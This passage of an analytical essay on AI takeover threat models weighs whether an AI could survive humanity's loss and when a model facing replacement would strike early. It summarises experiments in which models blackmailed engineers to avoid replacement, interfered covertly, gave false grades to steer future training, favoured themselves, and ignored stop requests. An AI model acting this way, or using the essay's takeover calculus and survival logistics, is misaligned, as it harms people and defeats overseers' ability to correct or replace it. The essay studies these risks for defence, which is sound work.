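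On this account, the AI would not need a chip industry when people died, as long as it could build one before the salvaged chips ran out. Byrnes thinks this would take a long time but that the AI would have long enough. Solar panels last about thirty years, and chips may last decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. A new chip industry could also be much simpler than today's, which companies have designed to be cheap. An AI in no hurry could use slow, wasteful methods that would bankrupt a human manufacturer.

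In an online discussion, a critic replied to Byrnes that robots and solar equipment depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic added that electricity grids would collapse within days and that rebuilding would be impossible without power. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels for this reason. Many home panels shut down when the grid does, but he said the AI, like a resourceful electrical engineer, could get around that with car batteries and ordinary parts. The critic then accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

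This concession applies only to an AI that has already moved onto equipment with its own power. One that ran only in large data centres would lose all its computing power when the grid failed. The critic also expects the first AI systems of this ability to need far more computing power than Byrnes assumes. Solar panels on a few rooftops could power a small team of AIs if each needed one chip, but if each needed ten thousand, the robots would have to get a data centre running before they had an AI to plan the work.

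Wear is less of a problem for the chips than for the robots. AI Impacts estimated that chips last only five to seven years, but an AI that salvaged 100 million of them, ran a million at a time and replaced them every six years would have enough for 600 years, provided the spares survived in storage.

Robots built from scrap might get worse with each generation. Suppose a factory-made robot could build four copies before it wore out, but each generation of copies could build only 80% as many as the one before. The seventh generation of copies would average fewer than one copy each, and the population would start to shrink. But that generation would have about 150 robots for each one the AI started with, so the AI would have had many workers and some time to learn to make better parts.

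Byrnes makes a good case that an AI would not strictly need to be self-sufficient on the day it attacked. But an AI that relied on salvage would be risking its survival on a process that nobody has tried, even on a small scale with people standing by to help. People can make that risk less attractive by keeping the most capable systems in data centres that need the grid.

### How many people an AI would need

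AI systems' dependence on people is a matter of degree. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of production, find out how many people could die without affecting the systems, and track how that number changes.

Much of the remaining work might not require skill. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which an AI supplies the knowledge for people's physical work, directing them through earpieces and watching through cameras on their heads. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything a person can, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

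Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee is unsure, but thinks it would take more like tens of millions of people, because the work robots can't do is spread all over the world. If the AI needed ore from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine to do whatever the robots couldn't. Other people would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Unless robots also provided the workers' food, medicine and housing, the AI would depend on farmers and doctors as well.

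How easily people could refuse to work for an AI depends on how many of them it needs. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be very hard to coerce all at once, and a strike in one critical industry might be enough to stop the AI. A few thousand would be much easier to threaten, bribe or recruit. Cotra therefore thinks takeover becomes a much more pressing concern once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, even if they are years from needing none.

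### Which fast plans this would deter

The deterrent for an AI that wants to survive depends on who would die and whether the AI still needs them. The judgements below are rough and assume that the AI understands its own situation and isn't relying on salvage.

| Fast plan | AI needs tens of millions of people | AI needs a few thousand | AI needs nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Strongly deterred | Strongly deterred | Not deterred, unless it would miss the extra output |
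| Kill most people | Strongly deterred | Weakly deterred if it can protect its workers and their supplies | Not deterred, unless it would miss the extra output |
| Kill ten million people and leave industry running | Weakly deterred | Weakly deterred | Not deterred |
| Seize power and keep people working | Not deterred | Not deterred | Not deterred |

An AI's dependence on human workers protects best against sudden extinction and much less against smaller catastrophes. Forty million workers would be only about 0.5% of humanity, so an AI that needed that many could in principle spare them and survive the loss of everyone else. But a disaster that killed 90% of people at random would also kill about 90% of those workers, so an AI that could not choose its victims would have to be much more cautious than one that could.

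The prospect of losing electricity a week after an attack won't deter an AI that has no goal of surviving, but its dependence on the grid still limits what it can do. Once the grid fails, the AI can no longer pursue survivors, so it could cause extinction only through a harm that would go on to kill everyone left without its involvement. It could still cause a catastrophe in the days before its machines stopped.

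Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay AI systems' independence to keep some bargaining power over them. Human control of power stations and chip factories would give people that power over an AI with long-term plans, but not over one with no interest in its own future.

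## When an AI would act early and when it would wait

An AI with long-term plans often has good reasons to wait. It may still need people to run the power stations it depends on, and its chance of success may grow as people give it more to do. But it can wait only while people keep it running. Developers regularly replace AI models with newer ones, so a system whose goals differ from its successor's may have to act before it is replaced or lose the chance.

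### A poor chance now or a better one later

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of taking over the world today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If it were sure that people would leave it alone, it would do better to wait.

Now suppose there is a 10% risk each month that people replace the AI. It then has a 28% chance of lasting the year, so waiting gives it about a 17% chance of success (0.9¹² × 0.6), which is still better than its 5% chance today. If the monthly risk is 30%, it has only a 1.4% chance of lasting the year, and waiting gives it a chance of success of under 1%, much worse than acting today. Acting today becomes the better choice when the monthly risk is above about 19%.

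Frequent replacement therefore encourages early attempts, but it may still make people safer. In this example, a system that strikes at once succeeds 5% of the time, while one that faces the lower risk of replacement and waits succeeds 17% of the time. This safety advantage shrinks if each replacement has the same reason to strike. Four independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, would have a 19% chance of at least one success, though people would probably change their approach after the first failure. A failed takeover could also be a catastrophe.

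An AI with little time might also try something smaller than a takeover. Suppose the system facing the 30% risk has a 25% chance of moving to computers that nobody can take back, where it could safely wait out the year. Its overall chance of success would be 15%, three times its chance if it attempted a takeover immediately. Developers should therefore watch a system especially closely when they are about to replace it.

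### What the AI would give up

A 5% chance may be better than waiting and still not be worth taking. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for takeover with its best plan that doesn't involve one. Five things affect the choice:

- how much the AI values its best cooperative option
- how much it would value the world it controlled after a successful takeover
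- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be by its own standards

The comparison matters only for an AI that makes plans, considers takeover as one of them, and cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help. For example, an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would need a month.

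Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting anything it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and C the value of cooperating. If the AI maximises expected value, it prefers attempting a takeover to cooperating when its chance of success is greater than (C − F)/(S − F). The table sets S at 100.

| Value of cooperating | Value of failure | Chance of success needed | Worth attempting at 5%? | Worth attempting at 60%? |
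|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 10 | −20 | 25% | No | Yes |
| 70 | 0 | 70% | No | No |

The system facing a 30% monthly risk of replacement therefore strikes only if cooperating is worth less to it than a 5% chance of takeover. Cooperating might well be worth more, since the system may value the work it can finish before people replace it, or expect its successor to carry on with something it cares about. Failure could also be worse than replacement, because people might undo its work and train later systems to oppose its aims. But if the system expects its replacement to destroy everything it values, cooperating is worth almost nothing to it, and even a 5% chance of takeover looks attractive.

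Carlsmith's main criticism of older arguments for AI risk is that they assume takeover would be very easy. If success is nearly certain, an AI needs only a slight preference for ruling the world to attempt a takeover, which is why Bostrom's paperclip maker might take over merely to check its work. If success is doubtful, the AI has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose. A successful takeover may also be worth little, just as someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom might not want one that they had to destroy with nuclear weapons first.

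An AI's objections to lying or killing also matter more when takeover is hard. A very powerful system might find a route that avoids everything it objects to, but one with a 5% chance of success probably has few routes. Training that reliably made AI systems averse to harming people could therefore do a lot to prevent desperate early attempts, even if it would not stop a superintelligence.

A system that values cooperation at 10 will not strike today, but it will strike if it survives the year and its chance of success reaches 60%. Until then, it may look harmless, as in Bostrom's covert preparation phase.

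### Why a party losing power may strike

Political scientists have studied a similar problem, which is why governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) draw on this work in a simple example of a war between people and AIs. The war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 45% to 55%.

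James Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) explains why such a deal can fail when one side is losing power. Suppose the side with 45% will have only a 10% chance of winning next year. Its rival could then expect 72% from fighting, and would have no reason to keep accepting 55%. The declining side can foresee this, so it may fight now for an expected 40%, even though both sides would prefer a deal that lasted. Its rival may sincerely promise to honour the deal, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger.

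Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) emphasises large and rapid shifts in power. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 40%, its rival could expect 48% from fighting next year, less than the 55% it already had, so the deal could survive.

An AI that expects to be weaker or gone next year is in some ways like a declining state. Its developer might promise to keep it running, then find the promise inconvenient once a better model is ready. But the comparison fails in at least four ways.

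A state can show its strength to get better terms. But an AI that revealed it could attack would give its developer an urgent reason to shut it down, so it may have no chance to bargain before it has to decide whether to attack.

A developer may also be able to end a conflict with an AI by retraining it so that the two no longer disagree, though the AI may regard that as a defeat. Governments can't rewrite a rival's aims in this way.

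The third difference is which side is losing power. An AI model may soon be replaced even as AI systems as a whole grow stronger. If the model expects its successor to share its goals, it can leave the takeover to the successor, as the system in *AI 2027* in effect does. People may then be the declining side, and Fearon's argument gives them a reason to shut AI systems down while they still can. Salib and Goldstein apply the argument to people in this way, and note that an AI that expected to be shut down would have less reason to trust people's promises.

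Finally, neither humans nor AIs necessarily act as a single player, although Salib and Goldstein treat them that way, much as Powell treats states. They suggest that millions of copies of one AI might act as a single player if they share their goals and can coordinate. People are divided among many companies and governments, so one developer could provoke an AI into an attack that endangers everyone else.

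### Experiments on models facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested how its model Claude Opus 4 would react to being replaced. It gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and left it only two real options, to accept replacement or to blackmail the engineer.

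Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in this and other scenarios. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to let a company executive die when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's.

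These rates don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". The blackmail test also gave a model only one opportunity, with no prospect of a better one, so it can't show whether a model would wait if waiting improved its chances.

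The researchers thought the models had calculated that harm was their best option, which would fit Carlsmith's framework. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a less strategic explanation of Claude's behaviour. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When Claude was acting as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when researchers gave it a different name. If this explanation is right, the blackmail is weak evidence of how a system with settled long-term goals would weigh its chances, though an AI playing a villain can still do real harm.

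Better training greatly reduced the problem. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar situations, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation.

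A perfect score is less reassuring if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost stopped blackmailing people, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), mostly concerns other kinds of failure. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at an AI laboratory and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 runs combined. Gemini said in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so it might have behaved differently if it had thought the situation was real. The researchers warn that they searched for dramatic failures and adapted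 the scenarios to particular models, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on how an AI acts when people are about to change its successors. Models had to grade transcripts in which an AI refused an instruction for ethical reasons. When the researchers said that an accurate grade would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false grade 85.6% of the time. When they said that a false grade would have that effect instead, the figure fell to 16.7%. It was only 4.4% when an accurate grade would still discourage refusals but the model could decline to give one. This supports Carlsmith's emphasis on the best cooperative option, because the model usually took an honest alternative when it had one. However, the researchers chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so the result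 may not apply to other disagreements.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to judge a proposed software upgrade. Each model saw the same test scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. Most of the models favoured themselves in both roles in over 40% of cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. They typically cited switching costs when they were the old system and dismissed them when they were the new one. A model might do this because it was playing its assigned role. The bias was weaker when the researchers described the replacement as a continuation of the model, as one would expect if replacement then seemed less of a loss.

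In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) tested stop requests, which are less final than replacement. They inserted them into recordings of AI agents at work and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time. Some confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often writing that they wanted to finish their work. One model, told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

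That is a harmless version of acting before an opportunity ends. The models resisted least when the request said that the team had cancelled the task. This suggests that they resisted more to finish the work than to stay switched on, although the wording of the requests differed in other ways too. Neither these results nor the blackmail rates are estimates of the chance that an AI would attempt a takeover.

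### Whether rights would remove the reason to strike

If an AI attacks because it has little to gain from cooperating, people could offer it more. Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Corporations already have these rights, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under present law, AI systems are property, and owners have strong reasons to replace any system that doesn't fully share their goals. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with made-up payoffs. An "attack" by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, while an attack by an AI aims to disempower or destroy humanity.

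| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

A right not to be shut down would probably not solve the problem by itself. A company could obey it by keeping an old system running but giving nearly all its computers to a newer one. The right would also burden people and give them little in return, so they would be tempted to abolish it later. An AI that expected this would have as much reason to act early as it did without the right.

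Trade could make cooperation more valuable to both people and AIs. An AI might provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. A court couldn't enforce an agreement between the two sides not to destroy each other, because the side that was attacked might not survive to sue, but it could enforce many small contracts. As long as both sides expected to gain from future deals, each would lose something by attacking.

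This requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers so it could spend its own time on more valuable work. They accept that this could fail if the AI was mainly short of something people need to live, such as energy. Trade would not guarantee peace either, because each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to. They therefore recommend granting the rights while AI systems are still weak, to show that people mean to cooperate.

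In the earlier example, if trade raised the value of cooperation from 2 to 10, a system with a 5% chance of takeover would no longer have a reason to strike. A system with a 60% chance still would, unless it valued cooperation at more than 60.

The main objection to giving AI systems property rights is that a hostile AI would have secure resources for a slow plan. Salib and Goldstein reply that weak systems could do little harm with money, and that overwhelmingly strong ones would win without it. For systems in between, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so the worst that rights could do is delay it. They admit that the delay might let an AI grow strong enough to make the conflict far worse. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and require them to disclose how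 they use their computing power.

This reply does not cover every case, because conflict is practically certain only with payoffs like those in the table. An AI that is unlikely to succeed and can cooperate on tolerable terms may have no reason to attack. If it would not have attacked early anyway, giving it rights would not prevent an early attack but would provide resources for a later one.

Reassuring an AI also conflicts with remaining able to stop it. Its property gives it a reason to cooperate only if it expects to keep that property, but resources that people can't readily take back are also what it would need for a slow plan.

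Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override AI rights if an AI did something terrible. That would help only if people discovered the AI's plan in time. A better arrangement would protect an AI's property while the AI behaved well and let people seize the property quickly if it didn't. People would need to see what the AI was doing, which is a good reason to accept Salib and Goldstein's view that AI systems should not have broad privacy rights.

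Even a well-designed system of rights would do little to deter an AI with no stake in the future, since the AI would not be giving up any trade it valued.
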